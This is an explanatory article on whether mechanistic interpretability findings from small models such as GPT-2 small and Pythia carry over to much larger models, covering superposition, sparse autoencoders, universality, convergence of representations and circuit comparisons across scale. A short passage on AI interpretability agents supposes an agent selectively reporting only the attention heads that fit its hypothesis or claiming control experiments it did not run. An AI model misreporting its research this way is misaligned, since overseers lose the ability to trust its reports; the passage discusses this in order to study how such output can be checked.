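# Whether interpretability intuitions from small and current models hold for larger models

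## What interpretability intuitions are and why model size matters to them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the numbers and connections inside a neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Developers choose how a network trains, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Researchers therefore have to recover those rules afterwards, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

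Interpretability intuitions are working expectations about how neural networks compute, formed by taking particular networks apart. Many of those networks were small. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew on thousands of hours spent studying neurons in vision models, chiefly the image classifier InceptionV1, and offered three claims about neural networks in general, which it called speculative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) turned to language models and started with toy versions of at most two layers, when OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96. Elhage and colleagues expected their findings to stay "at least partially relevant" for much larger models. How well such intuitions hold for larger models is now a practical question, because AI systems have begun to do interpretability research themselves and people must decide which of the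 results to believe.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then turns the last token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should fall on "Paris".

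Researchers call the running vector at each token the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result, and what a layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After two layers the stream at one token holds

e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where e is the token's starting vector, the a terms are what the attention part of each layer added, and the m terms are what the MLP part added. Since the total is a plain sum, a researcher can ask how much each part contributed. The stream has some hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

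The attention part of a layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current token's stream. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ilse Brandt" and has just reached "Ilse" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Ilse" and so raises the probability of "Brandt".

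The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and compresses the result back to the stream's width. Each hidden unit is called a neuron. An ideally readable neuron would, for example, fire on the word "blue" and stay near zero on everything else. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have fed into the stream as it has dimensions. Dense models run every MLP block on every token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, has many alternative blocks in a layer and sends each token through only some of them.

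### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally. InceptionV1, for instance, has families of units that respond to curves, with each unit responding to one orientation. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, the space of possible activation vectors at a given place in the model. A direction corresponds to a combination of neurons active in fixed proportions. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a feature. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activity predicts the concept it represents and that changing the feature changes the related behaviour.

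A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour. The "Ilse Brandt" prediction depends on a circuit of two heads. A head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head uses that record. The circuit therefore needs two attention layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two. Someone who had studied only one-layer models would never have seen this mechanism, so size affects what there is to find even among the smallest models.

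Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them combines 25 possible relations, which a researcher cannot tell apart. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions as long as few features are active at once. For example, InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature over neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. This does little harm because cars and dogs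 rarely appear in the same part of an image.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main tool for undoing superposition. An SAE is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, nearly all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds h from the few entries that are active. In the standard form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

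where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The length of z is the dictionary size, the number of candidate features the SAE can learn: a vector of 4,096 numbers and an expansion factor of 8 give 32,768. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention one dictionary entry that tracked a language dataset's categories more accurately than the dataset's official labels did. They add that, more often than not, a concept somebody cares about has no such tidy entry.

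Two further techniques test what a part of the model does. Ablation removes the part's output. If the induction head matters, ablating it makes the model worse at completing "Ilse". Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher runs "The capital of Italy is", saves an activation, inserts it at the same place in a run on "The capital of France is", and checks whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Patching locates only what differs between the two runs, so it can't locate what they share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

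### Five intuitions

Much interpretability work rests on some or all of the following expectations.

- (a) Concepts are directions in activation space.
- (b) Single neurons are mostly tangled, so a better set of units must be learned.
- (c) Separately trained models learn the same features and circuits.
- (d) A few components carry a given behaviour, and ablation can find them.
- (e) An explanation counts only if it predicts what interventions do.

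One reason to think that models represent concepts as directions is architectural. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. There is also experimental evidence, since simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in a model's activations, and adding a vector to the stream can steer what the model writes. This evidence supports the weak claim that some concepts are directions, but there are counterexamples to the strong claim that all are, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

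Researchers have already reversed their expectations about polysemantic neurons once. In 2020 Olah and colleagues thought that the typical neuron or direction was understandable and that polysemantic neurons were the obstacle. A year later the work on toy transformers left out MLPs, partly because researchers had had much less success with them, and the field then moved to SAEs. This reversal came with a change in the kind of model under study, so it is reasonable to ask what the next change in models will bring. In 2026 researchers reopened the question of how unreadable neurons are. Polysemanticity is also less closely tied to superposition than it appears. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which neurons become polysemantic even though the network has enough of them to give every feature its own.

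Olah's group described their evidence for universality, the third expectation, as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the border between fine and coarse texture, in four families of vision model. If universality held in full, they wrote, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Later work splits the hypothesis in two. Weak universality is the claim that models arrive at the same algorithms, and recurring attention patterns and circuits support it. Strong universality is the claim that models' internal representations converge, and the evidence for it depends on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. The most closely controlled comparison is between two training runs that differ only in their seed, the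 random starting point.

The idea that behaviours rest on a few components comes as much from a procedure as from a finding. A researcher picks a task, intervenes on components one at a time, keeps those that matter, and checks whether this circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own, a property called faithfulness. Sharkey and colleagues caution that researchers chose the tasks because they were easy to study, and that a circuit can match the model well on average but badly on individual inputs. They also note that some models contain backup components that take over when the main one is off, so ablation understates what the main one does.

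The fifth expectation is a standard of proof: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Olah's group met this standard for curve detectors by setting weights by hand and closely reproducing the originals. The standard exists because weaker evidence has misled people. When researchers look only at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly, they find plausible meanings even for directions chosen at random. In one experiment on BERT, an early language model, annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. The standard still applies to larger models, but meeting it takes more compute, because each intervention requires running the model and a large model has far more parts to intervene on.

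### From toy models to trillions of parameters

Researchers measure a model's size by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, calculated that language models grew by five orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2022. Interpretability research did not keep pace, and researchers did not choose the models they studied with larger ones in mind. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a statistical problem, asking which other models have a circuit found in GPT-2 and what a representative sample of language models would look like.

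| Size | Example | Place in interpretability research |
|---|---|---|
| One or two attention layers, no MLPs | Toy transformers | Elhage and colleagues worked out induction heads |
| 14 million to 410 million parameters | Pythia family | Trott compared one type of head across four sizes |
| About 124 million | GPT-2 small | Source of a much-cited circuit that picks the right name to end a sentence |
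| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | Anyone can download ready-made SAEs for it |
| About 70 billion | Qwen 2 72B | Near the limit for a lab with high-end chips |
| 405 billion | Llama 3.1 405B | Needs many chips and special software |
| About 1.6 trillion | Largest Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design | More than 12,000 times the size of GPT-2 small |

Most published work studies models in the upper rows. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest open model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Better open models existed by then, so they attribute the gap partly to engineering, since just running a 530-billion-parameter model takes a terabyte of chip memory. Makers of the strongest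 commercial models keep their parameters secret, so mostly only their own staff can study those models directly.

The survey's data end in 2024, but descriptions from 2026 are similar. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) observes that much research still uses simplified tasks and small models, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) says the detailed work has been done on small and mid-sized ones. The terminology also reflects this focus on smaller models. When Barez and colleagues sort models to choose an SAE, they call those with at least 10 billion parameters "large."

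### What separates the studied models from the cases to judge

An interpretability agent is an AI system that forms and tests explanations of a model's internals with little human help. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which a person names a topic, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 propose hypotheses, run experiments from a library of 32 methods, and check the evidence. People also need to check the output. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *SAEScientist-Bench* that agents often misread their own measurements, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that apparent agreement with human experts can hide deeper problems.

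Nobody can repeat every experiment that such systems run, so reviewers will judge results by whether they seem plausible. If an agent reported that two attention heads in a trillion-parameter model account for its refusals of dangerous requests, a reviewer whose intuitions came from GPT-2 small would find this believable, because circuits in that model tended to look like that. How reliable this judgment is depends on three differences between the models behind the intuition and the case being reviewed.

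*Not All Attention Is Equal* names three obstacles to interpreting models with more than 70 billion parameters: layers can combine in many more ways, researchers suspect that superposition is heavier, and effects may be spread over more attention heads. The effects of size are hard to separate from those of architecture, because large recent models often differ from GPT-2 in both. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) notes that earlier studies of scale had not controlled for this, so a change that researchers attributed to size may have come from the architecture.

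Capability does not simply track size. Developers have built strong models, such as Qwen 2 72B, that are well below the largest in size. A more capable model may compute with concepts people do not have, in which case a reviewer's sense of what looks natural could count against a true explanation. Even a tiny model can use unfamiliar methods. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The problem may come up more often with capable models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls it uncertain whether techniques from small models carry over to systems with abilities that small ones lack.

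The remaining difference is who did the research. Even if all five intuitions held at a trillion parameters, a reviewer would still not know whether the agent had run the control experiment it reported, or whether it had tried four hundred attention heads and reported only the two that fit its hypothesis.

Most of the available evidence concerns only size and architecture, because it is the easiest to collect. Developers release families of models that differ in little besides scale, and anyone can take the same measurement on each. Using a laptop, Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds at each size. In every size, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and more strongly, and the heads' position in the network varied much more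 than their timing. This is decent evidence that one simple mechanism persists across a thirtyfold increase in size, though the largest model tested has only 410 million parameters. Capability is harder to test this way, because once a model can answer questions its examiners can't, they have no known answers to check it against. The studies named above of how far to trust an agent's explanations all date from 2026.

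## Theoretical reasons to expect similarity or difference between small and large models

Few researchers can study the internals of the largest models, so anyone who applies an intuition from a small model to a large one is relying on an argument that the two should be alike. Some theoretical arguments imply that models become more similar and easier to interpret as they improve, while others imply that at some point they become harder to interpret.

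### Universality

Olah and colleagues thought universality was worth stating in a strong form even if it turned out to be false. They compared their three claims about neural networks to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

The case for universality is that certain features help with a task whichever network is learning it. Objects have curved outlines, for example, so any network that classifies photographs does better if it can detect curves. The texture-border detectors that Olah's group found are more persuasive evidence than the curve detectors, because nobody had expected them. When an unexpected feature turns up in several models, researchers are less likely to be reading their own ideas into the networks. In retrospect, texture-border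 detectors are useful too, since they help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background.

Trott makes a similar argument about language models and uses it to identify which mechanisms should recur. Induction heads are good candidates because they operate on tokens, which are also what the model must predict, and detecting that a sequence has occurred before helps predict how it continues. The argument is weaker for behaviour further from the training objective. For example, the task of predicting text gives no reason to expect a model to refuse dangerous requests using two attention heads rather than two hundred. A large model may also have room for a better solution than the one a small model learned, even if the task rewards both models in the same way.

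Two models that do the same task equally well with different features would be evidence against universality. Researchers have measured how much the features of separately trained models overlap, but the theoretical debate has mostly been about a broader kind of similarity.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn only from text and others only from images. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside, with images and text corresponding to the shadows. They suggest three causes of this convergence.

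- Multitask scaling: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a model that must do more has fewer ways to succeed.
- Capacity: if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, while two small models may settle on different approximations.
- Simplicity bias: networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and if this tendency strengthens with size, large models will not use their spare capacity on elaborate solutions of their own.

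All three are reasons to expect large models to resemble each other, but not to expect small models to resemble large ones. The capacity argument is even a reason to expect small models to differ from large ones. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a million parameters might represent dogs quite differently from one with a billion. If the hypothesis is right, a finding about one large model should apply to other large models better than a finding about GPT-2 small does.

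The paper also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some models train by learning to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its best, such a model assigns observations a and b the vectors f(a) and f(b) so that

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together and c is a constant. Apart from c, the right-hand side depends only on how often things occur, separately and together. If every picture corresponded to exactly one sentence and every sentence to one picture, a vision model and a language model would therefore arrive at the same similarities. Real data do not meet this condition. "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write and hard to draw. The derivation also covers only models that learn by contrasting pairs, whereas most language models learn by predicting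 the next token.

Even where the argument works, it doesn't establish that two models have the same neurons or circuits, which an interpretability researcher would want to know. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged but changes what each neuron responds to, so two models could have exactly the same similarities between inputs and no neurons in common. They could also compute those similarities with different circuits.

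### What the alignment scores measure

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each pair of models, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each item according to each model and counted how many appeared in both lists, a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour alignment. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 meant poor alignment or strong alignment with noise.

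Critics have since asked whether the upward trend is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone inflates many similarity scores. One reason is width. Several common measures build on the covariances between two models' activations, and for unrelated random vectors of dimensions d₁ and d₂, measured on n samples, the expected sum of squared covariances is

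d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

which is above zero and grows with width. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and two 80-layer models offer 6,400 pairs where two 12-layer models offer 144, so the deeper pair has more chances of a lucky match.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which picture, recomputing the best match many times, and treating the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, which compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour agreement. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and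 present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the surviving agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model given a picture of a car can find another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption finds the same make of car in any pose. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement stayed level when they kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so on their account the local structure that Gröger's group reported was agreement about broad categories.

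They also tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the recent models' alignment with vision levelled off instead of continuing the old trend. On the language benchmarks that Huh's group had used, the trend partly continued.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by a third group (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), defends convergence on different grounds. It points out that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once, since the local measures recorded only which items were related, while the global ones also depended on how far apart the items were. To get a global measure that ignores distances, the group built each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This agreement remained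 after the correction and rose with model size. When the distances also had to match within a strict tolerance, less than 6% of the original score remained and the trend with size flattened.

The result reflects global structure less than it appears to. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour pairs. This may be why the new measure has a rank correlation of 0.968 with the old one. You et al. used the same 1,024 items, so the objection about sparse collections applies to their study too.

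The researchers disagree partly about what deserves explaining. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, argues that science looks for universals, so convergence explains more than difference. Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, thinks the differences are more revealing and notes that the Wikipedia captions contained, by design, much the same information as the pictures. The AI researcher Jeff Clune doubts that any simple theory will cover a system with a trillion parameters.

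Researchers have also reached no consensus on what the models would be converging on, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but argues that the mathematics concerns only relations between data points and how often they occur together, so it does not justify Platonic conclusions about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* likewise questions whether a unified structure of reality causes the convergence. If models are alike because they train on similar internet data, then a model that learned mostly from its own trial and error might not resemble them, however capable it was. Huh and colleagues add that narrow systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures, may never converge with the rest.

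Most of this dispute is about whether text models match image models, which is a harder test than interpretability needs. Koepke's group found far more agreement between models that handle the same kind of data. With the enlarged collections, pairs such as OpenLLaMA's 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Six language models also ranked the similarities within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is fairly good evidence that language models organise their inputs alike, though it does not show that their neurons or circuits are alike. The hypothesis would be in doubt if stronger language models agreed less with each other on a large collection, after correcting for width and depth.

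### Olah's curve

Olah did not expect interpretability to rise with capability indefinitely. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a graph Olah used to show how interpretability might change as models become stronger. Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah but warned that it was his interpretation and not necessarily Olah's view.

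The curve of interpretability against model strength starts high because the simplest models are easy to understand. A linear regression, for example, has one coefficient per input. The curve then falls as models become complex enough to need real concepts but lack the capacity to express them, so they use confused approximations. It rises as stronger models form crisper concepts. Around human-level performance, it may fall again as models start to use crisp concepts that people do not have.

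The evidence for this curve was thin. Linear regression was the example for the low end. For the rise, Hubinger gave only one comparison, in which Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. These networks also differ in architecture, and InceptionV1 has only about a twelfth as many parameters. If the comparison supports anything general, it is a link between interpretability and capability, not size. Nobody had evidence for the final fall, since researchers had not yet examined models that strong. The vertical axis also had no units, so two people could disagree about whether a given model was higher or lower on the curve.

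Hubinger accepted most of the picture but thought the final decline in interpretability depended on who was interpreting the model. An unaided person might not be able to follow alien concepts, but a person with AI assistance might, in which case interpretability could keep rising or level off. The difficulty would then be knowing whether to trust the assistant's explanations.

The rising part of the curve would be wrong if stronger models in the same family had less clear features well before they reached human performance. The final fall would be wrong if people could readily understand the concepts of systems that outperform them. Researchers can check this with chess programs.

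### Interference in wider models

Superposition gives a more exact prediction, at least under simple assumptions. Suppose a model represents each feature as a random unit vector in d dimensions. A later layer detects a feature by taking the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If the feature is active at strength 1, it contributes 1 to the result. Every other active feature adds interference through its overlap with that direction.

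The typical size of an overlap follows from symmetry. Turn the space so that one of the two directions lies along the first axis. The inner product is then just the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The overlap therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. With k other features active at strength 1, the variances add, and the total interference has a standard deviation of

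√(k/d)

For k = 50 this is 0.31 at d = 512 and 0.08 at d = 8,192. Suppose the later layer treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that a feature is present. In the narrow model, about 5% of inactive features would exceed this threshold by chance, giving about 5,500 false positives among 100,000 stored features. In the wide model there would be practically none. If nothing else changed, features in larger models would be considerably easier to tell apart.

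Other quantities probably change with model size too. A larger model may have more features active at once, and if k rises from 50 to 800 while d rises from 512 to 8,192, interference is back at 0.31. The total number of stored features may also grow, and with it the number that could falsely appear active. Features also differ in strength, so one active at only 0.1 is barely distinguishable from noise of 0.08.

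The assumption of random directions is doubtful too. Training can reduce interference below the level expected by chance by letting features overlap when they rarely occur together, as with the cars and dogs in InceptionV1. Interference can also be worse than chance if related features point in similar directions and are active at the same time, because their overlaps then add up instead of partly cancelling. Fifty overlaps of 0.05 with random signs give interference of about 0.35, but fifty with the same sign give 2.5, which would be much larger than the signal.

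Lower interference does not make single neurons readable. If features are random directions, each has some component along every neuron, so every neuron responds slightly to every feature, however wide the model is. This is a reason to use methods that look for directions, such as sparse autoencoders, rather than reading neurons one at a time.

If superposition is heavier in very large models, as some suspect, the calculation implies that the number of features grows fast enough to use up the extra room. If researchers measured interference across a family of models and found that it stayed level or rose with width, the optimistic prediction would fail, most likely because the number of features had grown that fast.

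### Trott's five axes

So far "similar" has meant having the same features, agreeing about which inputs are close, or being equally easy to read. Trott's framework separates the ways in which a claim about a mechanism might hold in another model. A companion essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, describes a hypothetical researcher who finds that attention heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link adjectives to their nouns. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same job in a retrained copy. A more general version of the finding might still hold in another model, along any of five axes.

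| Axis | What the two models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Ablating the noun-phrase heads harms the same behaviour in both models |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | The heads appear after about two billion tokens in both |
| Positional | Where it is | The heads are halfway up the stack of layers in both |
| Relational | How it connects to other parts | An induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in both |
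| Configurational | Its geometry | The heads' weights occupy the same region of weight space in both |

Trott regards only the functional axis as necessary for calling two circuits the same, since different systems often do the same job in different ways. Similarity on the other axes adds confidence. The axes also help distinguish the earlier arguments. Universality is mainly a claim about function and relations, while the Platonic hypothesis concerns geometry and could be true of two models whose circuits differ on every other axis.

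Trott tested two of the five axes, the developmental and the positional, in an experiment on previous-token heads, and found that timing was more regular than position. He measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the immediately preceding token in ten English stories, at 16 points in training. A single curve based only on training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. Growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The curves of larger models agreed more closely, as the Platonic hypothesis would suggest. Position differed even among copies of the 14-million-parameter model, with the strongest heads forming in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others.

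The correlations need some caution, because any two quantities that start low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott also recorded the heads' attention patterns but did not ablate the heads, so the results do not establish that they perform the same function in each model. All the models had the same basic design and training data, and Trott describes the case as a lower bound, meaning that if findings did not generalise between models this similar, they would be unlikely to generalise elsewhere.

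Trott argues that automating the search for circuits in each new model would not make generalising unnecessary, because researchers would still need a way to describe which of the many circuits they found were alike. Ideally, a theory of generalisation would predict from the design of two models which mechanisms they share. The axes do not yet make such predictions, so no single observation could refute them, but they would be of little use if agreement along them were unrelated to how models are built. More specific claims are easier to refute. For example, if previous-token heads formed after two billion tokens in one model and fifty billion in another, a claim about when they form would not generalise to that pair, even if the heads eventually did the same job.

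## Comparing the same circuits across model sizes and architectures

To test whether models of different sizes use the same circuit, researchers need a task that all the models can do and a procedure they can repeat on each. The most common task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and later studies have looked for the same mechanism in other models.

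### How researchers find and score a circuit

The procedure has five steps, illustrated here with invented numbers.

1. Measure the behaviour. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. If "Mary" scores 15 and "John" scores 11, the logit difference is 4.
2. Write a paired prompt that keeps the grammar but removes the answer. "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" repeats no name, so nothing singles out one person as the recipient.
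3. Patch one attention head at a time. Run the original prompt, but replace one head's output with its output on the paired prompt. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 1.5, the task depends on that head. If it falls only to 3.9, the head contributes little.
4. Trace the information backwards. After finding the heads that act directly on the answer, look for earlier heads that feed them. A technique called path patching replaces a head's output only where it reaches a chosen later head and leaves its other effects alone.
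5. Run the circuit by itself. Replace every head outside the circuit with its average output on the paired prompts. If the logit difference is now 3.4, the circuit recovers 3.4 / 4 = 85% of the behaviour. This share is the circuit's faithfulness.

GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads that recovered 87% of that difference. The circuit relies mainly on three kinds of head. Duplicate-token heads mark "John" as a repeated name. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output. The circuit also contains induction heads, but here they help signal that a name has occurred before, instead of copying the token that followed it.

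If this account is right, a second mention of Mary should cause mistakes. When sentences such as "Mary had a good day" were added to the prompts, GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. Mentioning John again instead caused no such increase.

A high faithfulness score does not prove that a circuit is the right one. Wang's group also tried a simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for their preferred circuit. A stricter test, called completeness, removes the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and checks whether the two still score alike. They did for random removals, but the researchers also searched for and found sets of heads whose removal made the scores differ by as much as 3.09. When they removed all the name-mover heads, the logit difference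 fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

Patching heads one by one is slow in a large model, so most later comparisons estimate all the effects together. For an activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the paired prompt, the estimated effect on the logit difference D is

(a′ − a) · ∂D/∂a

which is the change in the activation multiplied by how sensitive D is to it. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring connections until the circuit is faithful enough. They rarely run the completeness test, which requires many more ablations.

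### One model family at several sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues applied EAP-IG to Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. They used IOI and three other tasks: choosing a pronoun to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

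The same kinds of head formed at similar times whatever the model's size. Name-mover heads, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens. To check whether the heads worked together in the same way, the researchers analyzed the IOI circuit of the 160-million-parameter model by hand and tested each of its steps in the larger models. For each step, they compared the damage from removing the expected heads with the damage from removing every head that could have performed that step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and more than 70% at the step that produces the answer.

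Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and the model's performance did not drop. This model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the circuits in larger models did. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of words that are already likely to be repeated, helped Pythia find the right name but made GPT-2 small worse at finding it.

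This is good evidence that one simple algorithm persists across a seventeenfold increase in model size. It is weaker evidence that larger models use only that algorithm, because the researchers tested for the steps they already knew, and other heads produced a large part of the effect at some steps.

Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Larger models also have more components, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the expectation that a few components carry a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured circuits as a share of all connections, and that share fell from 31% in Pythia's 70-million-parameter model to 3% at 1.4 billion. But it was 4% at 410 million and 9% at 1 billion, probably because the 1-billion-parameter model has 128 attention heads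 while the 410-million-parameter one has 384. Differences in design can therefore look like effects of size, even within a single model family.

### Shared algorithms with different parts

In Pythia, the algorithm stayed the same while the heads that carried it out changed. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a case where all the parts a network could use are known from mathematics. They trained small networks to combine elements of a group, a set of operations, such as rotations or reorderings, that can be performed in succession.

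Addition on a clock with 113 hours is a simple example. Starting at hour 40 and adding 90 gives hour 17. A network can solve this by representing each number as a rotation and applying one rotation after the other. Its logit for a possible answer c is then proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which is largest when c is the correct sum. The number k sets how far the hand turns for each hour, and any whole number from 1 to 56 works. Two networks can therefore use exactly the same method with different values of k, and a researcher who looked for the first network's rotations in the second would not find them.

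For other groups, matrices take the place of rotations. Five objects have 120 possible orders. Apart from a trivial one, six basic sets of matrices describe these reorderings. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on this task from different seeds. Most ended up using two of the six sets, typically the same pair, but some used other sets or more than two. All the networks they examined, across seven groups and two architectures, used the same general method. In the network they studied most closely, removing everything except the terms this method predicts left the error unchanged or reduced it.

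The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Networks tended to choose the simplest sets of matrices, but less consistently than the researchers had expected. More parameters did not lead to more varied solutions, since the transformers consistently used fewer sets than smaller networks without attention.

Language tasks have no such list. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar IOI circuit in a new model has no theorem for deciding whether it is a variant of the known algorithm or a different one.

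### Changing the architecture

*Architecture, Not Scale* compares Pythia with Qwen2.5, a newer model family from Alibaba. An attention head matches a query from the current token against keys from earlier tokens to set how much it copies of each token's information, called its value. Each head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 shares them among groups of six or seven heads. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory and is now common in large models.

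The study removed heads one by one, starting with those whose removal did the most damage, and counted how many removals it took for the model to lose 80% of its performance. The factual recall task used only facts that every model in the family could recall, such as the capital of France.

| Model | IOI | Repeating a random sequence | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
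| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
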